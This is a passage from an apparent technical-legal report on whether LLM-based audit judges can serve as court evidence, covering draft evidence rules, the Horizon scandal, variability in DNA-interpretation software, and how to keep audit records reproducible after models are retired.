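Proskauer says the Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees, decided at its June 2026 meeting not to proceed. Furman's report shows that his committee had already made that decision on 7 May. Furman's committee sent the Standing Committee the revised draft for information only, and planned to have technology experts examine the draft in the autumn.

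That meeting was scheduled for 15 October, and its agenda also included deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made forgeries. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes are difficult to detect, although only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had handled a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Rule 707 remains a draft with no legal force, so federal judges must use the existing rules.

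### Treating the machine as an absent witness

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes closing the gap another way, by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming article. Currently, no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally exclude the testimony.

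Under Bellin's proposal, some AI statements would still be admissible because the hearsay rule has many exceptions. An expert could also rely on an AI tool after showing that it is reliable. The proposal would mainly affect someone who repeated a model judge's verdict in court without being able to defend it.

Furman's committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is to bring the absent speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system. Bellin answers that the hearsay framework already separates statements courts should admit from those they should exclude. But many of its exceptions depend on the circumstances in which a person spoke or wrote, such as the routine keeping of business records. A model judge can produce verdicts routinely and still get about a third of them wrong, so courts would need to adapt the exceptions to account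 for error rates.

Ontario is relying more on disclosure. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent to the attorney general. Revised text is expected in November 2026. When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court could require the party to identify the system, training data, inputs and prompts, and to supply evidence of validity and reliability. If the court found that a party had used AI-generated material without disclosing it, the material would be presumptively inadmissible.

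The terms "validity" and "reliability" allow for the distinction in Blackmun's footnote. An Ontario court could ask an auditor both how often a model judge is right and how often it gives the same answer to the same input. A request for training data would be harder to meet, since an auditor who uses a commercial model normally has no access to it. The draft says only that a court "may" ask for this data, so the court could accept validation results instead.

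Prompts would be exempt from mandatory disclosure because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy, but a judge could refuse to admit the evidence if a party withheld them. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gives the example of asking an AI system to compare a worker's *lack* of productivity, rather than productivity, with that of colleagues. That wording could bias the answer against the worker.

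### Admitting a finding and believing it

A judge who admits an audit finding has decided only that the court may consider it. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how much weight to give it. Furman reports that many courts had treated the requirements of Rule 702 as questions of weight and left them to the jury. A 2023 amendment therefore states that the party offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the requirements are probably met.

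In the shop's lawsuit, the method might pass this test because the auditor measured the model judge's errors on 200 labelled transcripts. The supplier could then dispute how much weight the evidence deserves, because the auditor's 95% interval of 7.2–12.8% includes the contract's limit of 8%. But a civil claim usually only has to be more likely true than not. If the court considered every rate about equally plausible before the audit, an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 1.4 points would make it about 92% likely that the rate is above 8%. That could be enough for the shop to win, even though it would not satisfy a scientific journal.

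The supplier might also rerun the model judge and show the jury any of its verdicts that changed. Furman's draft note similarly suggests letting an opponent challenge an AI output with the system's earlier inconsistent answers, as a lawyer can confront a witness with an earlier statement. This is a partial substitute for cross-examination. If the auditor has fixed the model judge's random seed, the supplier should be able to try others.

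A court usually decides one dispute about past events, while a regulator may supervise hundreds of companies and can write its own rules for evidence. New York City, for example, requires impact ratios in a form that anyone can recalculate, although no general rule of evidence demands that. A regulator could reasonably insist on replayable checks to make companies easier to compare. But an audit that satisfies a regulator may still fail in court if nobody can show that the check measures what the lawsuit is about.

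### The presumption that computers work

English law made the opposite mistake from *Weber* by trusting computers too readily. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, after the Law Commission advised that it was impractical. Courts then returned to the common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

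The presumption makes sense for a traffic light or a clock, because faults are usually obvious and the other side can look for them. It proved disastrous when applied to Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Thousands of branches used it to record their sales and cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often held the local branch manager, known as a sub-postmaster, responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

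One fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, shows how a mechanical record can be consistently wrong. In 2015, a sub-postmistress serving the Scottish village of Dalmellington tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not close when it should have, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery four times. The accounts now showed £32,000, and she appeared to be £24,000 short. Anyone who added up the recorded deliveries again would still have got £32,000. To find the error, they would have had to compare the record with the cash that had arrived.

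The presumption required a defendant to produce some evidence that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records and the reports of known faults. Without those, a sub-postmaster could often say only that the figures made no sense. An audited company would be in a similar position if a court presumed that a fixed check was correct and the auditor refused to disclose its code or known errors.

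The truth emerged largely through a civil lawsuit by 555 claimants. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the original version had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024 through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act.

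The 2024 Act quashed the convictions but left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a three-month call for evidence on how to change the presumption for criminal cases. The ministry wanted to focus on evidence that software generates and exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Any rule strict enough for Horizon would be excessive for a kitchen scale, and the American committee had the same difficulty with thermometers.

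Contrary to the English presumption, Furman's draft note recommends that judges consider warning juries not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". That warning would apply equally to the shop's text search and its model judge. Jurors may be suspicious of a chatbot that changes its answer, but they have less reason to doubt a program that reports 59 violations every time they see it run.

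## DNA software: a randomised method that courts have examined

The judge in *Weber* contrasted Copilot with TrueAllele, a program that interprets samples containing several people's DNA. TrueAllele and the market leader, STRmix, both use random sampling, so they can give a slightly different answer each time they analyse the same data. American courts have often admitted their results anyway, which makes these programs the closest precedent for a model judge whose verdicts vary.

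Analysts used to compare DNA profiles by eye. That works well for one person's blood, but less well for skin cells on a gun that several people have handled. Laboratories examine places on the genome, called loci, where people differ. A person normally has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, so three alleles at one locus could come from two people or from three. When there is very little DNA, some alleles may not show up, and the process that copies the DNA for measurement also creates small false signals.

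### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

The programs report a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same measurements:

likelihood ratio = probability of the measurements if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the measurements if an unknown person contributed instead.

Suppose a stain contains DNA from a victim and one other person, who must have alleles 12 and 15 at one locus. The suspect has that pair, as do 2% of the population. The measurements have a probability of 1 if the suspect contributed and 0.02 if a random person did, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. If three independent loci each gave a ratio of 50, the combined ratio would be 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000.

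A ratio of 50 does not mean the odds are 50 to 1 that the suspect contributed. If any of 1,000 people could have left the stain, about 20 of the other 999 probably have the same pair. On this evidence alone, the suspect would have about a 1 in 21 chance of being the source.

In a real mixture, nobody knows for certain which alleles belong to the same person, and there are too many combinations to check them all. STRmix therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that tries combinations at random but spends most of its time on the plausible ones:

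1. The analyst enters the measured signals, which appear as peaks on a chart, along with the assumed number of contributors and the frequency of each allele in the population.
2. The program starts with a guess about each contributor's alleles and share of the DNA, and calculates how well the guess explains the heights of the peaks.
3. It changes the guess slightly at random. If the new guess explains the peaks better, the program adopts it. If the new guess explains them only a quarter as well, the program adopts it with a probability of one in four and otherwise keeps the old one.
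4. It repeats the previous step many thousands of times. The share of the time that it spends on a set of alleles becomes the weight of that set.
5. It uses the weights and the allele frequencies to calculate the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

A different random seed gives a different sequence of guesses, so the weights and the final ratio change a little.

### How much the ratios vary

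*A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Riman, Bright and colleagues, 2024) measured this variation by running the same version of STRmix at NIST, the FBI and New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR), where STRmix originated. All three used the same input files and settings but different seeds and computers. Changing computers added no variation, whereas EigenAI's outputs never matched exactly between two types of GPU.

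*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), the US government's review of the field, gives the results of the study, which covered 265 DNA profiles with one to six contributors. For over 92% of the ratios, the three institutions' results were within a factor of ten of one another. The researchers analysed the remaining profiles ten more times at one laboratory to find out why their results varied more. ESR has an interest in the outcome, but the researchers published every ratio, so outsiders can check the calculation.

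How much a tenfold difference matters depends on the size of the ratios. Ratios of 5 million and 50 million are both strong evidence that someone contributed DNA to the sample, but a ratio of 0.5 is weak evidence that they didn't, while a ratio of 5 is weak evidence that they did.

Laboratories reduce the risk of overstating the evidence by reporting a figure from the low end of the likely range. In *Revisiting the STRmix™ likelihood ratio probability interval coverage considering multiple factors*, Bright, Lee and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that STRmix's allowance for random sampling did not achieve the intended 99% coverage, though this allowance is only one of several cautious adjustments. Some laboratories also refuse to report any ratio below a million.

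Much larger differences appear when laboratories make their own decisions. In *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*, 174 participants analysed the same two samples. Random sampling had the smallest effect of the four causes that the exercise identified. The largest was the number of contributors that the analyst assumed, followed by the exclusion of some loci and differences in how laboratories processed the raw signals. Changing the program can matter more still:

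| What differed | What the researchers compared | Difference between ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and computer | 265 profiles, all with STRmix | Less than tenfold for over 92% of ratios |
| Laboratory decisions | A sample with little DNA, all with STRmix | Up to 400-fold; five participants excluded the suspect or reached no conclusion |
| Laboratory decisions | A sample with plenty of DNA, all with STRmix | Up to tenfold |
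| Program | 152 pairs of ratios from STRmix and TrueAllele | At least 10,000-fold for 26% of pairs |

The last row comes from a 2024 study that Butler and colleagues summarise. Its researchers considered only 9% of the differences informative, meaning they could affect the conclusion about a person. Many of the others involved ratios too close to 1 to count as evidence either way. But for one four-person mixture, the programs' ratios supported opposite conclusions and differed by a factor of more than ten trillion.

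### Two programs in one drug case

Such a disagreement reached a court in a federal drug case in California. According to *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023), STRmix found the evidence 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed to the sample. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Both results favoured the defendant, but TrueAllele's ratio was at least 50,000 times as large.

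Thompson concludes that such results rest on a "lattice of contestable assumptions" and calls for tests on samples from known contributors that closely resemble the evidence. TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics (2023), replies that STRmix used only about 10% of the data and that "both programs were right". STRmix ignores peaks below a threshold that the laboratory sets, whereas TrueAllele also models much fainter ones. Cybergenetics adds that STRmix's results moved further towards exclusion when the program was given more of the peaks. The company, which has a commercial interest of its own, also points out that the prosecution had hired Thompson.

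Another reply to Thompson makes a similar point about the inputs. It also objects to his suggestion that analysts vary the threshold in real cases, because they would get several ratios and still have to choose one. That choice should depend on whether the fainter peaks are real, not on which ratio looks better.

Both programs could be right even though they disagree. Two weather forecasters with different data can give different chances of rain on the same day, and both can have good records over many days. Butler and colleagues say that there is "no single, true likelihood ratio" for a sample, because the answer depends on the data and assumptions. But this defence works only if each program has a good record on similar samples, and explaining why the programs disagree does not show that either has one.

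### Why the Sixth Circuit admitted STRmix

The leading case, *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), concerned a pistol that police found in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Gissantaner had a previous conviction that made it illegal for him to possess a gun. STRmix attributed 7% of the DNA on the pistol, or about eight or nine cells, to a third contributor. It calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of Gissantaner being that contributor.

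The trial judge excluded the evidence, mainly because of doubts about whether Michigan's police laboratory had tested STRmix on samples with such a small contribution. Legal and forensic scholars supported that decision in a brief to the appeals court (Duke Law, 2020), but the court reversed it.

Sutton relied mostly on tests with known answers. Scientists can mix DNA from people they have chosen and see whether STRmix identifies them and excludes everyone else. In one peer-reviewed study, STRmix excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people who had not contributed to the mixture, and most of its mistakes came with low ratios. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had examined the program, and over 45 American crime laboratories used it. Michigan's tests included a contributor who had supplied only 4% of the DNA, and samples with less DNA than the third contributor had left on the pistol. The FBI and 31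 other laboratories had also tested small contributions.

The court considered how often STRmix is wrong about known samples, which is what Blackmun meant by reliability in his *Daubert* footnote. The opinion never mentions that the program's ratio changes between runs.

The tests can show that STRmix rarely implicates the wrong person, but they cannot confirm the figure of 49 million. If a program's ratios are correct, someone who did not contribute DNA should receive a ratio of 49 million or more at most once in 49 million tests. This is because measurements giving such a ratio are at least 49 million times more probable if the person did contribute, and no probability can exceed 1. A study of 300,000 people would therefore probably find no such case, even if the program exaggerated these ratios tenfold.

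Sutton also found it puzzling that the trial judge trusted STRmix's estimate of a 7% share but doubted its ratio for such a small contributor. That argument is weak, because a program could estimate each person's share fairly well and still overstate how closely a suspect matches.

### What the government review found

NIST published its review as a draft in 2021 and in final form in December 2024. Butler and colleagues call software of this kind the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but say that only tests on samples of similar complexity can show whether it suits a particular case. After public comments on the draft, they decided they could not assess how reliable likelihood ratios are across casework in general, largely because no true ratio exists to compare them with.

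They also found that the published test data were not detailed enough for outsiders to assess how reliable laboratories' practices are. This matters for *Gissantaner* because Sutton cited an FBI audit as confirmation that Michigan's laboratory followed the guidelines. Audits under the FBI's quality standards check whether a laboratory has carried out the required experiments, but Butler and colleagues note that these audits cannot assess how well the method performed in those experiments.

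Proficiency tests provide some outside evidence, but most use simple mixtures with plenty of DNA. One harder test used a four-person mixture with missing alleles. Participants assumed between three and five contributors, reported ratios from 100 to 10^28, and wrongly excluded a contributor seven times. They used several programs and did not all compare the same explanations, so random sampling was only one possible source of the spread in the ratios.

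### Later rulings and the source code

The review has affected two appeals. In *United States v. Anderson*, Bove (2026) describes *United States v. Russell*, a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit relied largely on the NIST draft. The court ruled that a trial judge's failure to hold a *Daubert* hearing on STRmix was not harmless error. The draft included a concern about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. The final version dropped that concern but kept the criticism of the published data.

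In March 2026 the Third Circuit, Bove's court, admitted TrueAllele evidence that linked Hunter Anderson to a gun with a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Bove held that peer review and general acceptance were enough without the outside assessment that NIST wanted. Of 42 validation studies, eight had been peer reviewed, and the government's expert, who had founded Cybergenetics, was an author of seven of them. He put the chance of a false match in this case at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody could have tested anywhere near that many people, so the figure depends on the model being right.

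Anderson also wanted the source code. Bove ruled that the government did not have to provide the code to show that TrueAllele was testable. The defence already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and access to a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Cybergenetics had also analysed the evidence with five unaffiliated programs and got similar ratios. In an earlier case, a court had let defence experts inspect the code under a confidentiality order. One of them testified for Anderson but did not identify a specific fault from that inspection.

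Running a program on known samples is the better test of whether it works, but reading the code can reveal errors that rarely affect the output. Comparing programs can also reveal errors. A 2021 comparison with STRmix uncovered a coding error in the part of EuroForMix, an open-source competitor, that handles false peaks. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* notes that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts, has stressed the importance of independent code review.

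### How far the precedent extends to model judges

These rulings should help an auditor whose model judge varies between runs. Neither opinion requires identical results, and Bove treats the number of runs as a choice the TrueAllele analyst may make. If courts can accept a randomised method in a criminal trial because its errors on known cases are rare, variation alone is a poor reason to exclude a model judge from a contract dispute.

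But DNA programs are easier to defend than model judges in other ways. Their developers can state the probability model, including how tall a peak should be for a given amount of DNA and how often an allele goes missing. When STRmix and TrueAllele disagree, an expert can compare their results at each locus and find the assumption responsible. An auditor can read a model judge's stated reasons, but the reasons given by Shergadwala's judges often changed even when the verdict stayed the same.

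A laboratory that mixes DNA from three volunteers knows who contributed, but an auditor checking whether an assistant promised a refund has to rely on human labels, because what counts as a promise is partly a matter of interpretation. The auditor could write transcripts containing obvious promises, but success on those would be weak evidence of success on subtle ones, just as success on simple DNA mixtures is weak evidence that software can handle a sample of eight or nine cells from a gun.

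Laboratories test a particular version of the software with their own equipment before using it in casework. New York City's medical examiner's office (NYC OCME) tested STRmix 2.7 this way with one DNA kit and one type of instrument. An auditor can do the same with a saved copy of an open model, but a company that provides a model as a service may change or withdraw it.

DNA programs also answer one narrow question, so evidence about them accumulates across many laboratories. A model judge can apply any rubric, so a low error rate in detecting refund promises is no evidence that it can recognise discrimination or dangerous advice.

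The auditor's task is easier in one respect. Where people agree on whether a transcript contains a refund promise, the auditor can count the judge's mistakes directly, whereas no laboratory can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture. The shop's auditor also claims much less than the expert in *Anderson*. A few hundred labelled transcripts can support an estimate that about 10% of conversations break a rule, but not a claim that the judge is wrong once in 146 trillion verdicts.

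## Checking an audit result again years later

Suppose the shop's auditor finishes in December 2026 and the supplier first disputes the result in 2032. By then the model judge, the shop's assistant and much of the software around them may have disappeared. The two sides could still attempt up to five kinds of check, depending on what the auditor saved:

| Later check | What must survive | What a mismatch could mean |
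|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the record is complete | The audit plan, a list of every attempted run, and the files on that list | Someone lost, removed or never saved part of the record |
| Recompute the statistics | Every verdict, the human labels, and the analysis code with its random seed | An arithmetic mistake, an undisclosed exclusion or a different version of the data |
| Score the transcripts again with the same judge | Transcripts, rubric, exact prompts, settings, raw judge outputs, the judge's weights, its software and the hardware details | Normal variation between runs, a change in the judge, or verdicts that it never gave |
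| Score the transcripts with a newer judge | Transcripts, rubric, and an anchor set with human labels and the old judge's verdicts | A better judge, a changed standard or an earlier mistake |
| Run the audited system again | The system's weights, instructions, tools and data, and the test messages | Normal variation, a changed system or a wrong result in the original audit |

The checks lower in the table generally require more of the original audit materials to survive, though a newer judge can score the transcripts if the original judge is no longer available. An auditor who calls a result reproducible should therefore state which of these checks an outsider could carry out. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, likewise recommends rating access, software versions and legal openness separately instead of awarding a single badge.

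### Missing records and missing verdicts

An outsider needs a list of what a record should contain to confirm that it is complete. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, put 60 cases based on consumer complaints through three stages of processing by a language model. Each case came in four versions, so the plan required 60 × 4 × 3 = 720 calls. A ledger lists all 720, but the results have 713 rows because seven calls failed with address or timeout errors. Without the ledger, an outsider could have mistaken the 713 rows for the complete experiment.

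A ledger also shows how much missing verdicts could change the result. If the shop's auditor had lost 7 of 1,000 verdicts, they could change the flagged rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. The auditor should mark them as missing and give the reason. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) makes this a rule in its proposed format for AI records, which forbids software from replacing an unavailable measurement with a zero or a default score.

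Recomputing the statistics takes little storage, but it requires the individual verdicts as well as the totals. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a program that repairs an AI agent's instructions and tests each repair on questions it did not use to write that repair. In one test on 100 such questions, the repair corrected ten answers and spoiled two, a net gain of eight. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The same net gain could also come from 30 corrected answers and 22 spoiled ones, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

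Nakajima saved only the net gain for two earlier runs, and the program's log did not include the outcome for each question, so nobody can now do this calculation for those runs.

The three studies below differ in how much an outsider can check:

| Study | Can outsiders recompute the statistics? | Can they read the model's raw responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman | Yes, including the random resampling behind the intervals | No |
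| Nakajima | Yes, apart from the detailed results of the two early runs | Only if Nakajima releases the stored responses |
| Sunkavalli | Yes | Yes, for all 110,571 calls |

Without the raw responses, an outsider can check Rahman's arithmetic but not whether the software interpreted each response correctly. Nakajima's program can also replay a run by returning the stored responses instead of calling the model again. A successful replay confirms that the rest of the software behaves as before, but provides no evidence that the model would repeat its answers.

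Auditors who keep raw outputs can also correct a faulty check. Ozturk and Aydiner compared models with 252 million and 642 million parameters, and a text match scored them at 8.0% and 8.8%. They later discovered that the text match had accepted some wrong answers. They no longer had the outputs to rescore, so they can't say whether the larger model was better.

### Judges that their providers retire

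To score the transcripts again with the same judge, the supplier needs access to that judge. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and all requests to the model fail once it is retired. In an older version, Anthropic promised at least six months, so the notice period can change while an audit record is being kept.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but previews may get as little as two weeks. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. The mini versions of both, the two judges in Yagubyan's study of flip rates, will shut down on the same day.

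Sunkavalli submitted the study of essay graders in August 2026. By late January 2027, Anthropic will have stopped directly offering three of the study's six Claude judges, although Amazon, whose service Sunkavalli used, sets its own retirement dates. Newer judges may not last much longer, since Anthropic guarantees Claude Fable 5.2 only until 9 November 2027, less than two months before the first Illinois audits can begin.

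The settings and services used in an audit can also disappear. The version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that specifies a temperature. To repeat an audit recorded at "temperature 0", an auditor would need an older version of the interface and a model that still accepts the setting. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service, including customers' graders, and its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. An auditor who had kept the rubric only on the evaluation service would have had to copy it before then.

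A model's weights can survive its retirement. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. In principle, an old judge could still rescore stored transcripts, and a court might order the company to run it. But the commitment doesn't include access for auditors, and Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative research among the downsides of retirement.

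Anthropic has said that it is exploring ways to keep some models public after retirement. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the first retirement it carried out fully under its new commitments, it made an exception to its usual practice of shutting a model down entirely. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models, because its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, which might suit a large company involved in a lawsuit but probably not a small business.

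The promise to preserve weights also ends if Anthropic shuts down. The blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggests that the company should arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case. An auditor who needs a record to last until 2035 cannot control whether that happens.

### Choosing a judge that the auditor can keep

An auditor can avoid these problems by using an open-weight judge, a model whose weights anyone can download. The auditor can store the weights with the prompts and a container that holds the software, and nobody can withdraw that copy.

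The disadvantage of an open-weight judge is that it may be less accurate than a hosted one. Suppose the shop's original judge, with its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.97, is a hosted model, and the best available open-weight judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95. The open-weight judge would misjudge 65 of the 1,000 transcripts on average, compared with 37 for the hosted one.

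When estimating the violation rate, additional human labels can compensate for the open-weight judge's lower accuracy. With 200 labelled transcripts and the PPI++ method, which combines a judge's verdicts with human labels, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for the open-weight judge and 1.4 for the hosted one. The open-weight judge would need about 285 labels to match the hosted judge's precision. Labelling 85 more transcripts seems worthwhile for a judge that an opponent can still run in 2032. The hosted judge is more useful in a dispute about one customer's conversation, though a person should read that transcript anyway.

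The difference in accuracy between open-weight and hosted judges depends on the task. Sunkavalli's open-weight judges, from Meta and Qwen, correlated with human scores about as well as the hosted ones did. But the small open model Qwen 3 8B was much more sensitive than leading hosted judges to the order of two answers.

An auditor can also run both a hosted judge and an open-weight judge in 2026 and save both sets of verdicts. If the hosted judge is no longer available in 2032, the supplier can still rerun the open-weight one and look up how often the two agreed. The rerun may not match the original verdicts exactly on newer hardware, so the auditor should record which hardware the open-weight judge ran on.

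### Software that stops running

Even a fixed check can be repeated years later only if its software still runs. ReScience's *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* invited scientists to rerun the code behind papers they had published before 2010, changing it as little as possible, to see whether they got exactly the same results. Of the 22 reports that the journal ReScience C published, only two are marked as failed reproductions, although the organisers had expected most attempts to fail. The successes include a program in Applesoft Basic, a language for the Apple II home computer.

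These figures probably make old code look more durable than it is. The scientists were rerunning their own programs, which they understood better than a stranger would. About half of the 43 papers they proposed never led to a published report, and the organisers had little interest in reports that said only that the code was lost. Other software has stopped working much sooner. Researchers assembled a collection of search-engine experiments in 2015 so that anyone could repeat each one with a single script, and four years later most of them no longer worked.

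Attempts by outsiders to reproduce published research are a better comparison for an audit. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers that used language models and were published at two leading software conferences, ICSE and ASE, in 2024. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and another 15 had gaps that could not be fixed. The researchers chose 18 papers that used OpenAI models and seemed to have everything needed, and tried to rerun them without contacting the authors. Only five were complete enough to run. The researchers partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce the other three.

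Many of the 18 papers had more than one problem:

| Problem | Papers affected, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Unspecified or conflicting software versions | 6 |
| Faults in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |

The retirement of the models was the only problem the authors could not have prevented, except by choosing a different model. An auditor can prevent the other problems by listing every software version and storing the software in a container.

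Conference reviewers had given some of these papers a badge certifying that their files were complete and reusable. About a year later, half of the papers with that badge did not meet its requirements. Before signing the report, an auditor could reduce this risk by asking someone outside the team to rerun the analysis on a clean computer.

### Linking a new judge to the old one

If the original judge is no longer available, a newer one can score the stored transcripts, but its scores may not mean the same thing, as Sunkavalli's version changes showed. Auditors can convert one scale into the other if both judges have scored the same anchor set.

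Suppose the shop's auditor also has the judge score each reply for helpfulness, from 0 to 100. On 100 anchor transcripts, the old judge's scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the new judge's average 50 with a standard deviation of 8. The auditor can convert the new scores like this:

score on the old scale = 60 + (10 ÷ 8) × (new score − 50).

The shop's assistant averaged 61 in 2026. In 2032 the new judge gives the current assistant an average of 52, which is equivalent to 60 + 1.25 × 2 = 62.5 on the old scale. The assistant therefore appears to have improved slightly, even though its unconverted average is 9 points lower. If the old pass mark was 65, the equivalent on the new scale is 54.

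If the two judges' anchor scores have a correlation of 0.8, converting one judge's scores to the other's scale adds a standard error of about 0.6 points near the average, which the auditor must combine with the sampling error of the two audits. Yes-or-no verdicts have no scale to convert, so the auditor uses the new judge's error rates on the anchors to correct its flagged rate.

The old judge must score the anchor transcripts before its provider retires it, and a 60-day notice period may be the last chance to do this. An auditor who misses that chance can still compare the new judge with the human labels, but can't convert the old judge's scores to the new judge's scale unless the old judge had already scored some of the anchor transcripts.

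Errors accumulate if the auditor calibrates each new judge only against the one before it. On Sunkavalli's 1,000-point scale, a single calibration usually left a false change of no more than 13 points. If five calibrations in a row each had an independent error of that size, the combined error would be about 29 points (13 × √5). Calibrating every new judge against the same human labels avoids this.

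The anchors also need to stay out of the new judge's training data, or the judge may do better on them than on other transcripts. Sunkavalli tested for this by asking each judge to continue an essay from its first 150 words and comparing the continuation with the original text, and found no sign that any judge had memorised the essays. An auditor can lower the risk by not publishing the anchor set.

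### Why a verdict changes

Linking the scales makes averages comparable, but individual verdicts can still change. Suppose the assistant told a customer, "Don't worry, you won't be out of pocket." The old judge cleared the reply in 2026, and a newer judge classifies it as a refund promise in 2032, but the later verdict is not necessarily correct.

The auditor should first read the old judge's raw output. If the judge's output was "violation" but the software recorded "no violation", the original audit contained an error unrelated to the quality of either judge. The same is true if the stored prompt shows that the old judge received only part of the conversation.

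If the record is in order, several people should read the reply using the 2026 rubric, without knowing either verdict. If they find a promise, the new judge was probably better at applying the original standard. If they don't, the new judge may be mistaken or may be applying a stricter definition of a promise. A newer rubric can also make the standard stricter, so the new judge should score the transcripts with the original rubric first.

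If a later result differs from the 2026 one because of a mistake in the record or a better judge, that is a reason to correct the 2026 result. If it differs because the standard is now stricter, that is a reason to hold future assistants to the new standard, but it doesn't show that the supplier broke the contract in 2026.

People should also read a random sample of the transcripts on which the judges agree, since both judges may have made the same mistake.

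### Running the audited system again

The supplier might instead want to test the original assistant again with the same customer messages. The assistant would write new replies, so this tests the system as well as the audit check. The supplier would need the model behind the assistant, the shop's instructions to that model, and any tools and customer records the assistant used. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date of its original version. A shop that had built its assistant on GPT-5 could then be unable to run it, even if it had kept everything else.

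Angermeir and colleagues' study shows how hard it can be to interpret a mismatch. They repeated most of the five working experiments 30 times and calculated a 95% range for each result. One of the original papers found that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of its Python programs and 85.5% of its Go programs into other languages. They repeated this experiment 15 times, and neither figure rose above 56%. The original paper did not state which version of GPT-4 it used, so nobody can tell whether its figures were wrong or came from a different version.

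In another case, the conclusion changed. The original paper proposed adding certain information to prompts to improve a model's summaries of code. When Angermeir and colleagues tested this with a possibly newer version of GPT-3.5, the extra information still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP worse than the baseline.

A result counted as reproduced if the original figure fell inside the new 95% range. This test becomes more lenient as results vary more between repetitions. In a study of security flaws, precision (the share of flagged programs that really had a flaw) ranged from 50% to 82% between repetitions, so the original 75.2% passed easily. In a study of software that organises computer logs, one original score of 0.881 failed because the new range was 0.896 to 0.902, although a difference that small would rarely matter. An auditor should therefore decide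 beforehand how large a difference would change the audit's conclusion.

Recording the model's dated version helps but may not be enough. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that commercial models can change in ways that their version names do not reflect. OpenAI says it does not make changes that affect a dated version's outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has established how well this holds in practice.

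Once a system is no longer available, the stored transcripts are the only direct evidence of how it behaved. If an auditor can preserve only part of the record, they should prioritize the transcripts, because both people and future judge models can reassess them.

### How long the law requires records to last

Laws on record-keeping set different periods for different parts of the record:

| Rule | What someone must keep | Minimum period |
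|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation | The provider's technical documentation for a high-risk AI system | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, logs | The logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | Six months |
| AS 1215, a US auditing standard | The auditor's working papers from the audit of a listed company's accounts | Seven years after the auditor releases the report |
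| Illinois AI safety law | The developer's copy of the full audit report | As long as the model is in use, plus five years |

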